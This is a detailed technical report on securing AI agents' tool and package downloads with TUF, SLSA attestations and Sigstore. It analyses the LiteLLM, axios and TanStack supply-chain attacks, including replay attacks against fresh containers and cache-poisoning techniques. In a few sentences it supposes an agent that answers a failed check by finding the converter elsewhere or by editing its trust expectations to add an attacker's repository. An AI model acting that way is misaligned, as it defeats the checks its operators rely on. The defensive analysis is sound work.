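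*Tool release metadata v1*, the open-source project Morphir's rules for applying TUF to its tools, allows three sources for the first root file. It can be built into the client, installed by an administrator, or imported by a user who has inspected the repository's identity, a digest of the root file's contents. In each case, someone other than the agent decides whether to trust the root file, and an agent that trusts whatever root file it finds would skip that decision.

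Many sources of skills offer nothing for a TUF client to check. Most skill loaders accept the address of any Git repository, according to *skills registry threat models* (2026), and "version" tends to mean whatever the main branch contains at download. Lock files for skills, where they exist, typically record a name and version but no digest.

An organisation can make some unknown sources known to its agents by running its own TUF repository. Open Source Security's *RSTUF with Kairo de Araujo* (2025) describes how an organisation could check outside packages for vulnerabilities, licences and signatures, then list the approved ones in that repository. Its agents would need only the organisation's root file. A registry could also delegate a set of paths to a new source's keys. Either way, someone has to list the package or delegate to its source before an agent can use it, so an agent that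 needs an unlisted converter must wait or do without it.

When an agent has several configured repositories, TUF keeps the keys and files of each one separate, and the application must decide what to do if two of them offer pdf-heron. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) criticises TUF for having no way to show which registry has authority over a name. The paper's claim that TUF assumes a single trusted repository is too strong, because the specification allows several, but TUF has no rule for choosing between them. Some skill loaders search a skill index first and, if the name is missing, silently try npm or PyPI. An attacker could register that name on PyPI, and the file would pass TUF checks if PyPI had them. The harness therefore needs its own rule that ties each name to one repository.

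TUF doesn't examine the contents of the files it delivers, so it can deliver a skill, an MCP server or model weights as easily as a package. But if a verified skill tells the agent to install something with pip, that download has TUF's protection only if pip uses TUF too.

TUF also leaves it to the application to handle a failed check. An agent that sees only an error message may look for the same converter elsewhere, so the harness should treat a failed check as a refusal and bring in a person if the task can't continue.

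### When the environment keeps no record

Agents often run in a container, an isolated environment that the harness deletes after the task. TUF's specification does not cover clients that start empty each time, so what follows is inferred from the order of checks.

The rollback rules compare new version numbers with those in the stored files "if any". A new container has the root file from its image but no stored timestamp, snapshot or targets files. It has nothing to compare with, so it accepts an old set of files as long as they are correctly signed, consistent with each other and unexpired. If the repository signed a timestamp file at time p with a lifetime L, an attacker can replay it to an empty client while

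current time < p + L

A client with stored files rejects anything older than its last update, even within that period.

Suppose the list has a lifetime of one day. An attacker copies it at 09:00 on Monday, the fixed converter comes out at noon, and a long-running client updates at 13:00. At 08:00 on Tuesday, the attacker sends Monday morning's list to that client and to a new container. The long-running client rejects it, but the new container accepts it and installs the vulnerable converter. After 09:00, both would reject it.

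Without stored versions, a client's rollback protection is reduced to freeze protection, and its strength depends on the expiry dates the repository sets. Morphir recommends at most 24 hours for the timestamp file. The information company Thomson Reuters (2026) runs a TUF repository whose status page in June showed a timestamp file with a week left before it expired. The client's clock also matters more, because a container with a wrong clock and no stored versions may accept expired files. Samuel and colleagues warn that attackers who can change the system time may be able to hide updates.

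Stolen keys are more useful against a client that has no stored version numbers. In the rollback example, the client's stored numbers stopped an attacker who had the timestamp and snapshot keys. Without them, an attacker with the timestamp key can present any unexpired snapshot file, and one who also has the snapshot key can present any unexpired targets file. Under Morphir's recommended limits, snapshot files expire within 7 days and targets files within 30.

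A container can also accept revoked keys. Suppose its image contains root version 5, and the registry publishes version 6 to revoke a stolen timestamp key. An attacker who controls the connection can withhold version 6, and the container will keep accepting the stolen key until version 5 expires, which could take up to a year under the PyPI plan. A client that has already saved version 6 will reject the stolen key.

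The other protections mostly still work. The mix-and-match check compares files within one download, and the length limits and final digest check don't depend on history. Fast-forward attacks become less of a problem, since an empty client has no inflated version numbers that would make it reject valid updates.

The remedy is to keep the metadata outside the container, in storage that the harness controls and the agent's commands can't alter. At a minimum, the harness should save the newest root file. Morphir's rules require clients to keep the root file whenever the cache is cleared but let them delete the other metadata, so a client with an empty cache probably has the same gap until it next updates.

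Saving metadata would also reduce traffic. Kuppusamy and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a new PyPI user would download about 1.5 MB of metadata with a first package, or 69% of the size of an average package. For returning users, it was 5–9%. An agent that starts each task with no saved metadata would download as much of it as a new user every time.

### Where TUF is in use

*PEP 458*, last modified in February 2025, has the status "Accepted", meaning that PyPI had approved TUF but not finished introducing it. The proposal dates from 2013, and its backers shelved it in early 2019 until the Python Software Foundation found funding. EuroPython's conference talk announcement, *It's happening* (2024), said the plan had not yet reached production, and Open Source Security reported the same in May 2025. Kairo de Araujo, who had worked on the PyPI plan, developed the Repository Service for TUF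 (RSTUF) to handle the difficult work of managing the metadata. Its first stable version came out in August 2025 (de Araujo, *RSTUF v1.0.0 Release*, 2025).

Even when complete, the plan will give PyPI only a limited form of TUF. The keys that sign for individual packages would stay online so that new releases become available immediately. This departs from TUF's goal that clients should not rely on online keys when choosing which files to install. An attacker who took over PyPI's signing server could therefore sign malware, although PyPI could use the offline root keys to recover. For now, PyPI offers build attestations for some packages, including one from September 2026 for version 7.0.1 of TUF's Python library.

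TUF's most relevant deployment for agents is in Sigstore, the signing service behind many build attestations. To verify a Sigstore signature, a client needs the current public keys and certificates of Sigstore's own services, which Sigstore distributes through a TUF repository. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) describes the plan for launching the repository: five people from different organisations and regions would create keys on hardware tokens during a live stream and sign the first root file. An older Sigstore guide sets the default threshold at three of the five. Kukkonen's *rewriting root signing* (2024) calls the system little known but critical to security, and reports that the project had just rebuilt it with new tools. Compatible clients automatically fetch and check new metadata whenever they sign or verify something. A harness that checks attestations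 with such a client therefore already uses TUF, but only to get Sigstore's keys, not the package.

Companies that run a private Sigstore face the same distribution problem. Petrov (2026) set one up and found it impractical to copy the trusted keys to every environment by hand, so he turned to TUF.

A repository can use TUF without following the recommended practices. Samuel and colleagues recommend that even small projects require two signatures for the root and targets roles. The Thomson Reuters repository required only one signature for each, from the same person, so anyone who stole that person's keys could replace every other key.

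No registry of agent tools or skills is publicly known to publish TUF metadata, though two proposals for protecting agents refer to TUF. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* suggests using it inside each registry alongside the paper's own method for proving which registry published a file, and *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) cites the specification. None of the TUF deployments described here is known to distribute model weights.

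## SLSA, build attestations and dependencies loaded at runtime

TUF would have let the malicious versions of LiteLLM through, even though they did not come from LiteLLM's public source code. A build attestation can reveal such a mismatch, and SLSA specifies how build platforms should produce attestations and how others should check them. SLSA (2025) released the current version of the specification, 1.2, in November 2025.

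### What a build attestation contains

SLSA recommends writing attestations in the format of in-toto, a framework for securing the steps of software production. An in-toto statement attaches claims to one or more files, which it identifies by digest. In-toto leaves open what the claims are about, and SLSA defines the ones that describe a build. For version 2.4.1 of pdf-heron, the invented PDF converter, the main fields might look like this:

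| Field | Meaning | Value for pdf-heron |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The finished file and its digest | pdf-heron 2.4.1, 7c1e…a94f |
| `builder` | The platform that ran the build | GitHub Actions |
| `buildType` | The kind of build, which determines how to read the parameters | A GitHub Actions workflow |
| `externalParameters` | The choices of whoever started the build | Repository heron/pdf-heron, tag v2.4.1, workflow release.yml |
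| `resolvedDependencies` | Files that the build fetched | The exact source commit, and perhaps some libraries |

A SLSA build attestation has no separate field for source code. It records the reference to the repository as a parameter and the code itself as a dependency of the build.

A matching digest in the `subject` field shows that the attestation is about this file, but a verifier can tell whether the file is official only by checking the source. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, lets the build process report the digest of its own output without confirmation from the platform. An attacker could therefore run a build in their own repository and claim that it produced the genuine converter. According to the draft, this is harmless because any build can output a given file by copying it, and the attestation would still name the attacker's repository.

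### How Sigstore signs it

A build platform can sign attestations with a permanent key, but then it has to protect that key for years. With Sigstore, each key is used for one signing and then thrown away:

1. The build platform gives the running build a short-lived token that names its repository and workflow.
2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
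3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow's identity for about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the attestation and deletes the private key.
5. The program records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

The verifier needs Sigstore's root keys, which Sigstore distributes through TUF. It uses these to check the certificate, the signature and the log entry, whose timestamp must fall within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. Publishers who monitor the log can also discover signatures that someone else made in their name.

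Verification then identifies the workflow that signed the attestation, but doesn't establish whether everything that ran inside that workflow was harmless. Malicious code in the workflow can request a genuine certificate, so a malicious release can have a valid attestation, as TanStack's did.

### One rule with five conditions

SLSA's *Build* sets out how to verify an artifact. Its main steps amount to one rule, under which the harness accepts the file only if

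valid signature **and** H(file) = digest in the attestation **and** expected builder **and** expected source **and** expected parameters

Each condition stops a different attack on pdf-heron:

| Condition | Attack that it stops |
|---|---|
| Valid signature | The attacker builds from another repository and edits the attestation to name heron/pdf-heron |
| Matching digest | The attacker alters the finished converter and attaches the genuine attestation |
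| Expected builder | The attacker uses a poorly protected build platform and tampers with the build there |
| Expected source | The attacker builds a modified copy of the repository on GitHub Actions |
| Expected parameters | The attacker builds the official code with a debugging workflow or an unofficial compiler setting |

A file with no attestation fails the first condition. SLSA also recommends refusing a file if its attestation contains parameters the verifier doesn't recognise, because an unknown parameter might change the program's behaviour.

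The rule assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish to the registry but can't write to the source repository and has no insider access to trusted systems. The LiteLLM attackers fit this description fairly well on the day they uploaded their files. An attacker who can change the official repository can meet all five conditions.

### Who sets the expectations for an unfamiliar tool

An agent that has never seen pdf-heron can still check the first three conditions. Checking the signature and digest requires no knowledge of the package, and a verifier usually has one list of trusted builders for all packages, so the harness can include that list. If the converter passes, a reputable platform built it from the repository named in the attestation. This rules out a file that somebody built on a laptop and uploaded with a stolen token, but not a build from an attacker's copy of the repository.

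To check the source and parameters, the harness needs values specific to pdf-heron. SLSA describes three ways to get them.

Trust on first use compares each version of a package with the one before, so it rarely helps an agent in a temporary container, which usually has no record of earlier versions. A harness could partly make up for this by checking the registry's release history. If the last twenty releases of pdf-heron came from heron/pdf-heron and the newest one has a different source or no attestation, the harness can refuse it even if it has never installed the package. A new package has no such history, and an attacker who controls the registry could falsify the history by removing old attestations.

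The publisher can also state the expectations. SLSA recommends doing this through an authenticated channel and preventing one person from changing the values alone, for example by requiring a second person's approval. A repository address in the package's description wouldn't be a reliable source, because whoever uploads a malicious version can write that description too.

In the third arrangement, the package name determines the source. In the programming language Go, for example, a package's name is the location of its repository. An agent that asks for a Go package has therefore already stated the expected source, even if nobody has used the package before. That source is only correct if the agent has the right name.

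A registry could do the comparison when a publisher uploads a file. SLSA recommends this wherever possible because it helps all the registry's users, which would include agents that check nothing themselves. The check doesn't protect them if an attacker later takes over the registry. A registry or company can also sign the result of its check in a verification summary attestation. The agent's harness then only has to trust that verifier and confirm that the summary is for the package it requested. SLSA lists a proposed design for an npm provenance policy, but it is still a draft.

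The agent must not be able to edit the expectations, wherever they are stored. Otherwise, an agent whose installation fails might try to fix the problem by adding the attacker's repository to the list.

### Build levels and source levels

SLSA groups its requirements into tracks, each of which covers one part of the supply chain, and divides each track into levels. The Build track concerns how far a verifier can rely on the attestation:

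| Level | Requirement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | Provenance exists, possibly unsigned | Reveals mistakes, but anyone can forge it |
| Build L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Reveals changes made after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Makes tampering during the build much harder |

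At L2, malicious code in a build might still reach the signing key or interfere with another build on the same platform. L3 is meant to prevent both, but it doesn't cover a malicious insider at the platform. A verifier therefore decides how much to trust each platform and may treat one that claims L3 as only L2.

SLSA 1.2 added the Source track, which covers the step before the build. At Source L1, the publisher keeps the code in a version control system. At L2, SLSA's *Source* requires each branch to have a continuous, unchangeable history and the system to issue an attestation for each new revision. At L3, the system enforces the organisation's own technical rules, such as a required test, and at L4, a second person must review every change.

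In the attacks on tj-actions and Trivy, the attackers moved release tags to malicious commits. At Source L2, the source control system must block attempts to move protected tags. An administrator might switch the protection off first, so under SLSA, consumers should accept the system's attestations only if they also trust it to control its administrators.

No SLSA level covers an artifact's dependencies. A converter at Build L3 can use a font library that has no provenance. SLSA left dependencies out so that publishers could start work without waiting for every supplier before them, including whoever built the compiler.

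Under SLSA's draft list of threats, a Build L4 platform would itself have to ensure that `resolvedDependencies` is complete, for example by fetching everything before the build starts or by intercepting the build's network traffic. Version 1.2 doesn't require this list to be complete. Build L4 is still unsettled, and another part of the draft specification describes it only as a future direction. Its possible requirements date back to SLSA's first version and include pinned dependencies and reproducible builds. Smith (2025), in *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA*, asks for the same additions after using SLSA at the software company SAS.

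The other draft is the Dependency track, which concerns the organisation that takes in other people's software.

### Threats A to I

SLSA labels the threats along the supply chain from A to I and gives a real case for each. The last column summarises the mitigations in version 1.2 and the current draft:

| Threat | SLSA's example | Does SLSA address it? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Malicious publisher | SpySheriff, malware sold as anti-spyware | No |
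| B. Unauthorised source change | A contractor's malicious commit at SushiSwap | Partly: it can require review, but not good review |
| C. Compromised source control system | Malicious commits on PHP's own Git server | Partly: it doesn't cover flaws in the system's software |
| D. Wrong source or build parameters | The Great Suspender, not built from its supposed source | Yes, if the verifier has expectations |
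| E. Tampering during the build | SolarWinds | Largely, at Build L3 and with a trustworthy platform |
| F. Upload of an unofficial file | Codecov, where the attacker used leaked credentials | Yes, if the verifier requires provenance |
| G. Tampering in the registry or on the way | A researcher's mirrors of popular registries | Yes, if the consumer verifies |
| H. Wrong package | A package with a name similar to Browserify | Partly: not typosquatting |
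| I. Unsafe use | Default passwords | No |

SLSA's protection is strongest against threats D to G in the table. SLSA calls F, which includes the LiteLLM case, the most direct threat because it is the easiest to carry out. Protection against all four comes from verifying the attestation, so an agent that installs without checking gets little protection.

For threat A, SLSA advises consumers to find some other reason to trust the publisher, such as an active user community or a reputation the publisher could lose, and calls this a judgement with no straightforward answer. An agent that has just found pdf-heron through a web search has little to base that judgement on.

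Even Source L4 only partly protects against threat B, which covers authoring and reviewing. Two reviewers can conspire, a reviewer can miss malicious code that looks harmless, and many reviewers approve changes without reading them.

H matters more for agents than its single row suggests. *Defender's Perspective* (Kydyraliev, 2024) attributes typosquatting and dependency confusion to package managers that identify packages only by name. In dependency confusion, a public package takes the name of a private one. Expectations can stop this, because a company knows where it builds its own packages. They don't help with the misspelled pdf-herron, because a harness that looks up expectations under that name will find those for the impostor's package.

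A genuine, correctly built converter can also do harm if the agent gives it access to every folder on the machine and runs it on a malicious file. This is threat I, which no attestation affects.

### What SLSA leaves out at runtime

In SLSA, a dependency is an input to a build. Software that a program loads only at runtime is in a different category. SLSA's draft list of threats includes a program that installs a compromised library on the user's machine and then loads it. The list offers no mitigation, because SLSA's threat model "does not explicitly model runtime dependencies" and instead treats each one as "a distinct artifact with its own threats".

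This sentence covers most of what an agent fetches in the middle of a task. Suppose a platform builds pdf-heron on Monday at Build L3, and the package requires "glyphkit 1.0 or later", the invented font library. An agent installs the converter on Thursday, and the installer picks the newest glyphkit, a malicious version published that morning. Monday's attestation can't describe a file that didn't exist yet, so it remains valid even though the agent runs the malicious library.

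SLSA's approach is to check glyphkit separately, against its own attestation and expectations. If the harness does this for every file, SLSA's protections against threats D to G apply to each one. This would be a large improvement on checking only the package the agent named. On the FutureSearch laptop, for example, the MCP server was not malicious, so only a check that covered LiteLLM could have found a problem.

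The difficulty is the number of files. If a package needs n packages in total, and each has a usable attestation with probability p, independently of the others, the harness can verify all of them with probability

pⁿ

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann et al., 2019) reports an average of 79 implicitly trusted packages per npm installation, which makes n equal to 80. With p = 0.99, the whole set passes about 45% of the time, and with p = 0.9, about 0.02%. Projects by the same maintainers tend to adopt attestations together, so real attestations are not independent and the true pass rates would probably be higher. But a rule that refuses any incomplete set would still refuse many ordinary tools, even if nearly every publisher took part.

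Separate checks also miss problems with the set as a whole. An attestation doesn't expire, so an old version of glyphkit with a known security hole still passes. The harness needs TUF's signed lists or a vulnerability database to detect this. SLSA also doesn't determine whether glyphkit belongs in the set, so every check succeeds even if the publisher of pdf-heron adds an unnecessary but correctly attested library.

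Some files never pass through the installer, so a check built into it can't cover them. For example, a converter might download a language pack when it first starts, or a skill might instruct the agent to fetch a script from a website. Build L4 would address the equivalent problem during builds by having the platform control the network, but SLSA does not require this on the machine where the software runs.

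Some packages run code during installation, so the harness has to download the whole set and check it before installing any of it.

Checking each artifact separately therefore closes the gap only if every download passes through a point where it is checked and someone has decided how to handle files without attestations.

### Could controlled intake serve an agent?

According to SLSA's draft *Dependency Track*, most open-source projects don't publish the attestations that recursive checking would need. The track therefore calls for the organisation that takes in the software to sign its own attestation of how each package entered.

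At L1 (Inventoried), an intake platform records the name, version and digest of each dependency. At L2 (Controlled), the organisation sets up its builds to get all packages, including indirect dependencies, through the platform. The platform checks each file's integrity, verifies the publisher's signature if there is one, and signs its record. At L3 (Screened), network rules block every other route, and the platform must also record whether it found and verified attestations from the original publisher.

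L3 includes two protections against packages that attack the platform. No process that has run a package's code may have access to the signing key, and taking in one package must not affect another. The draft cites the Shai Hulud worms, malicious npm packages whose installation scripts stole credentials and used them to publish more malicious packages. Such a script could sign a clean record for itself if it had access to the signing key.

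An agent could request pdf-heron from a container that can reach no package registry except the company's platform. The platform would download the converter and glyphkit, check them, and apply the company's policies, which might include a seven-day wait and a malware scan. It would then serve both files or refuse. It would also record that pdf-heron brought in glyphkit, so investigators could later find every task that received the library.

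This partly solves the problem of missing expectations, because the platform can also accept a package on the basis of a verified attestation from the publisher, a distribution channel that the organisation trusts, or the organisation's own admission process. The platform could still admit an unfamiliar converter without an attestation if a person approves it or if the scan and the waiting period reveal no problems. The company is responsible for the quality of that decision. Under L3, the draft's overview table lists malware feeds, deny-lists and a minimum age for releases, but the detailed requirements prescribe none of them. They only require the platform to record the policies it applied, so a platform with no admission policies can reach L3 by recording an empty list.

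The draft covers only third-party build dependencies and leaves runtime dependencies and developer tools for later, so a company could copy the design for its agents but couldn't claim a Dependency level for them. L2 also requires builds to use fixed versions and recorded digests, but an agent choosing a new tool has neither. The platform would need to choose the version and record the digest before the agent receives anything.

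Blocking other routes is harder for an agent than for a build, because a build can usually do without the open web, while an agent may need it to research its task. An agent that can read a web page can copy a script from the page into a file and run it, without a download passing through the intake platform. The company would have to restrict what the agent can execute as well as what it can fetch, or accept that the platform covers little besides packages.

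### How many packages have attestations

Adoption started with the registries' largest build services. SLSA's blog reported in May 2023 that GitHub had opened npm provenance as a public beta, which let maintainers publish Build L2 provenance signed through Sigstore. PyPI also offers attestations, but they are optional on both registries. According to the Dependency track, most open-source projects don't yet publish SLSA attestations, but it gives no percentage. This claim covers both Source and Build attestations, so it doesn't show how many packages have a Build attestation alone.

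As long as attestations are optional, a missing one is weak evidence of an attack. A harness that requires them will reject many legitimate packages, but if it accepts packages without them, an attacker can leave the attestation out. The harness can avoid part of this problem by flagging a release without an attestation only if the package's earlier releases had them. This check would not have helped with LiteLLM, because its earlier releases had no attestations.

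Installers have mainly checked digests. Pip has a mode that rejects any file without a recorded digest, and npm compares downloads with the digests in a lock file. Neither check verifies a package's source or builder. npm introduced its provenance check as a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, which examines packages after they are installed, when any installation scripts have usually already run.

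Trusted publishing protects users even if they check nothing. The publisher tells the registry which repository and workflow may release the package. When that workflow runs, it proves its identity with a token from the build platform, and the registry gives it permission to upload for a few minutes. If the publisher has also deleted any old upload tokens, attackers have no permanent token to steal.

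LiteLLM's attackers used such a token. If LiteLLM had used trusted publishing and had no permanent token, they would have had to act from inside the release workflow. That is harder, but perhaps not much harder in this case, because the compromised Trivy scanner already ran in LiteLLM's build pipeline. An upload from the workflow would have carried the correct identity, and the registry would have accepted it.

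### Proposals to add agents to SLSA

At least two GitHub proposals would extend SLSA to cover agents explicitly. *Proposal*, by razashariff, suggests four levels for deployed agents. Agents at L0 have no provenance. L1 requires signed agent code and digests of the tool definitions. L2 adds a signed build attestation and requires each tool to be pinned by SHA-256 digest. Agent L3 would require SLSA L3 provenance for the code, tools, model and configuration.

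These levels suit an agent whose parts are known before it starts. A tool that the agent discovers during a task has no pin, so the agent would have to either refuse it or drop below L2. The proposal doesn't explain how an agent could add a tool and keep its level. L3 also assumes that a model can have Build L3 provenance, although training a large model doesn't look much like an ordinary software build.

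SLSA's tracker marks the proposal as "Done" but shows no assignee and no linked change to the specification. "Done" most likely means that the maintainers closed the discussion. SLSA lists only the Build Environment and Dependency tracks as work in progress. The Build Environment track concerns tampering with the machines that run builds.

The second proposal is about agents that build software rather than agents that load it. ScopeBlind, which makes a tool that signs a receipt for every action an agent takes, asks SLSA to recognise the programs that run agents as build platforms. It argues that a chain of receipts already meets Build L1 and L2, and that a key in secure hardware would meet L3.

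The claim for L1 is plausible, since L1 requires little more than a record. L2 requires a hosted platform, but an agent's receipts may come from a program on the developer's own laptop. Keeping the signing key in hardware prevents thieves from copying it. However, L3 also requires isolation between builds, and a compromised laptop could still use the hardware to sign a false receipt. The proposal would still be useful, because receipts could show afterwards which files an agent fetched and in what order.

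### How many past attacks this would have stopped

SLSA lists ten real cases: nine for A to I, plus event-stream, a JavaScript package that became malicious through a dependency. According to SLSA, the framework could have helped in seven of the ten, by a rough count. The exceptions are SpySheriff, the Browserify impostor and the default passwords.

The cases were chosen to illustrate different threats, so seven in ten is not a success rate. Typosquatting gets one row however often it happens. The expected help also varies considerably. According to the SLSA documentation, checking every dependency would have prevented the event-stream attack by that route, whereas for PHP the claim is only that a better-protected system would have been a harder target. The case for G was a researcher's demonstration, with no victims.

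The 2019 paper that introduced in-toto examined a larger set of 30 past compromises. Both are analyses of what would have happened if the publisher had produced the right records and the consumer had checked them. They can show that a design addresses those attacks, but not how much protection an agent gets from a registry where many packages have no attestation.

The attacks of 2026 show how much depends on that assumption. A rule that accepts only files with an attestation from the official repository would have blocked both malicious versions of LiteLLM, and probably version 1.26.1 of Microsoft Agent Framework, which the attackers seem to have uploaded directly. But on 24 March the same rule would also have blocked every genuine version of LiteLLM. Anyone who wanted to use the library would already have exempted it from the rule, and exempting the whole package would have let in the malicious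 version 1.82.8.

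## axios and TanStack, one attack without an attestation and one with

LiteLLM's earlier releases had no attestations, so nobody could have noticed that one was missing. A week after the LiteLLM attack, on 31 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. Current axios releases normally carry attestations, but the malicious versions had none. On 11 May, other attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications, with genuine attestations. An agent that decided what to install solely by checking for a valid attestation would have refused the malicious axios versions and accepted the malicious TanStack packages.

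### A personal account instead of the release workflow

*Re* (Solar Designer, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes the post-mortem by axios's lead maintainer. About two weeks before the attack, somebody posing as the founder of a real company contacted the maintainer. The maintainer then received invitations to a convincing Slack workspace with fake staff profiles and, later, to a video meeting. During the meeting, a message said something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the supposed update, which was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control a computer. It gave the attackers the maintainer's npm credentials. Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group.

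The attackers published axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC and 0.30.4 at about 01:00. They added one dependency, plain-crypto-js, without changing the library's own code. The dependency's name resembled that of a genuine package, and its installation script downloaded another trojan. npm removed both versions at 03:15, which was slow for a package with over 100 million downloads a week. VentureBeat reports that the security company Huntress saw the first infection after 89 seconds and found at least 135 infected systems among its customers.

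Accounts differ on which credential the attackers used. Field Effect names a long-lived npm token, while *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) describes a direct upload from the maintainer's logged-in session. The post-mortem mentions only account credentials. The maintainer had two-factor authentication on, but it didn't stop the upload.

All the accounts agree that the attackers bypassed the project's release workflow, and npm's records confirm it. Tafani-Dereeper found that GitHub Actions had published 1.14.0 through trusted publishing, but the entry for the next version, 1.14.1, listed the maintainer's personal account and no trusted publisher. The maintainer's email address had also changed to an anonymous one. AutoDoc Security Notes, a security blog, adds that the malicious versions had no provenance and no matching commit in the source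 repository.

The evidence is less clear for 0.30.4. The maintainer said the project had set up trusted publishing only for its 1.x versions and that the older 0.x line still relied on a long-lived token, so a 0.x release without a trusted publisher was probably normal.

Trusted publishing didn't protect axios's users because it gave the workflow permission to publish without taking that permission away from the maintainer's account.

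### Which installers would have refused axios

npm itself would not have refused 1.14.1, because it checks provenance only in a separate command. A rival installer, pnpm, had a suitable setting. According to pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*, the "no-downgrade" trust policy blocks a version if the evidence about its publisher is weaker than for earlier releases, for example if a trusted publisher released the earlier ones and this one has no evidence at all. Axios 1.14.1 fits that description exactly. The setting existed before the attack, since Kochan, in *pnpm 10.22*, a release announcement from November 2025, describes how to make exceptions to it. But users had to switch it on.

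The rule allows exceptions because honest publishers trigger it too. Kochan's example exempts particular releases of chokidar and webpack, two widely used packages. Another installer, aube, has the same policy, and its documentation, *Trust policy downgrades*, lists some harmless causes: a maintainer publishes a release by hand, a shortcut skips the job that creates the provenance, or two version lines use different release methods.

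Axios was in the last of these positions. An installer that compares each version with everything published before it, as aube does, would refuse 0.30.4 because 1.14.0 had a trusted publisher. It would probably also refuse genuine 0.x releases for the same reason. A user who needed the 0.x line would have had to make exceptions, and an exception for all of axios would have let in both malicious versions.

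After the attack, at least one more tool, npq, began checking for this warning sign. It examines npm packages before installation, and by 7 April its release notes listed detection of "provenance regression", with axios as the example (SourceForge, 2026).

### How outside code reached TanStack's release job

The TanStack attackers got their own code to run inside the official release job. That job had permission to publish, so they didn't need a maintainer's password or npm token.

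TanStack's *Postmortem* describes three weaknesses that the attackers had to combine. The first was in a workflow that measured how a proposed change would affect package size. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project from a fork, which is their own copy of the repository. GitHub normally runs code from a fork without the main project's privileges, and it may require a maintainer's approval before running a newcomer's code. TanStack's workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which grants the main project's privileges and skips that approval. The workflow then built and ran the fork's code.

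The second weakness was that the size check and the release job shared a cache, a store of downloaded packages that speeds up later builds. The workflow's author had tried to isolate the untrusted part by giving it read-only permissions, but these didn't stop it from writing to the cache, because GitHub used a separate internal token for that. The attackers' code saved altered files where the release job would later look for them. The attackers then changed their proposal so that it appeared empty, and closed it.

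Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change, which started the release job. The job restored the altered files, and the attackers' code ran. The third weakness was that this code could take the job's identity token from the machine's memory. npm accepts that token as proof that an upload comes from TanStack's release workflow.

The tests failed, so GitHub Actions skipped the workflow's publishing step, but the malicious code uploaded the packages to npm directly. A second release job, started by another merged change, did the same about six minutes later. The attackers published 84 versions in all, two for each package.

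According to SLSA's account of the incident, the resulting attestations recorded GitHub's hosted machines as the builder, TanStack/router as the repository, and the release workflow on the main branch. These details were all true, and the official source code was clean because nobody had merged the attackers' proposal. The table compares the two attacks.

| | axios 1.14.1 | TanStack packages |
|---|---|---|
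| What the attackers controlled | A maintainer's computer and accounts | Code running inside the release job |
| Identity behind the upload | The maintainer's personal account | The official release workflow |
| Attestation | None | Genuine, with the correct builder, repository and workflow |
| SLSA check with full expectations | Refuses | Accepts |
| "No-downgrade" policy | Refuses | Accepts |
| Other signs of trouble | No matching commit, new email address | Release jobs marked as failed |

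### Spread to packages for AI developers

The malicious TanStack packages contained a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, after the earlier Shai-Hulud worms. It ran during installation and collected cloud credentials, GitHub and npm tokens, and the keys that developers use to log in to other machines. It then found the other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware.

In *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, NewMaxx (2026) reports that the attack had affected at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions on npm and PyPI by 12 May, but warns that the totals were still changing and depended on who was counting. The affected packages included the npm and PyPI libraries for using Mistral's language models and guardrails-ai, a Python library that checks a language model's inputs and outputs. An agent building an AI application could plausibly install any of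 these.

NewMaxx attributes the wave to a group called TeamPCP. Tafani-Dereeper links TeamPCP to the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks in March but considers the axios attack unrelated to the group's campaign.

The damage also extended to companies that only used the packages. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that attackers got into the company's GitHub environment through TanStack but did not reach its customers' production systems.

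### Level 2, not level 3

Several reports said that the malicious packages had valid attestations at SLSA's Build level 3. The signatures were valid, but the SLSA project rejects the level 3 claim because npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, which doesn't require the platform to isolate builds.

The SLSA project says the attack violated three of level 3's isolation requirements. A build must not be able to plant false entries in a cache that another build uses. It must not have access to the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance. It also must not influence the environment of a later build. The project concludes that a platform that met level 3 would have blocked this route of attack.

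The conclusion is correct but partly follows from the definition, since a platform that allows cache poisoning doesn't meet level 3. An agent's harness still has to identify which platforms do meet it. A harness that required level 3 and correctly treated npm's built-in provenance as level 2 would have refused the malicious TanStack packages, but also the genuine ones and every other package that had only npm's built-in provenance. A harness that treated that provenance as level 3, as those reports mistakenly did, would have accepted the packages containing the worm.

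Publishers on GitHub can reach SLSA level 3 by building through a shared workflow that somebody else maintains. According to SLSA, this moves the trust to whoever controls that workflow. No SLSA level covers the `pull_request_target` mistake, because SLSA doesn't assess whether a project's workflows have safe triggers or unnecessary permissions.

### Does the attack discredit provenance?

Some critics think the TanStack compromise shows that provenance checks the wrong thing. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) points out that from npm's side these were legitimate, signed releases. It argues that most of the software supply chain still assumes a package from the real publisher does what it claims.

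The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland had already raised a related objection, that trusted publishing would not have helped axios because the attackers had taken over the real maintainer's session and the malicious release would have been signed and confirmed as genuine. This is wrong about 1.14.1, which arrived without an attestation even though axios used trusted publishing for that release line. The underlying worry is reasonable, however. Tafani-Dereeper reports that the attackers also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account, so they might have managed to release through the official workflow. That would probably have left a suspicious commit or workflow change in the public repository, and so more evidence there than their direct upload did.

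SLSA replies that provenance records what happened during a build, and that consumers need a policy to decide whether that was good enough. Level 2 still protects against impostor packages, because an attacker can't produce an attestation from the real repository. saltdata reports that TanStack took a similar view in its own follow-up, which said that provenance, trusted publishing and two-factor authentication all worked as advertised and that the workflow's design was at fault.

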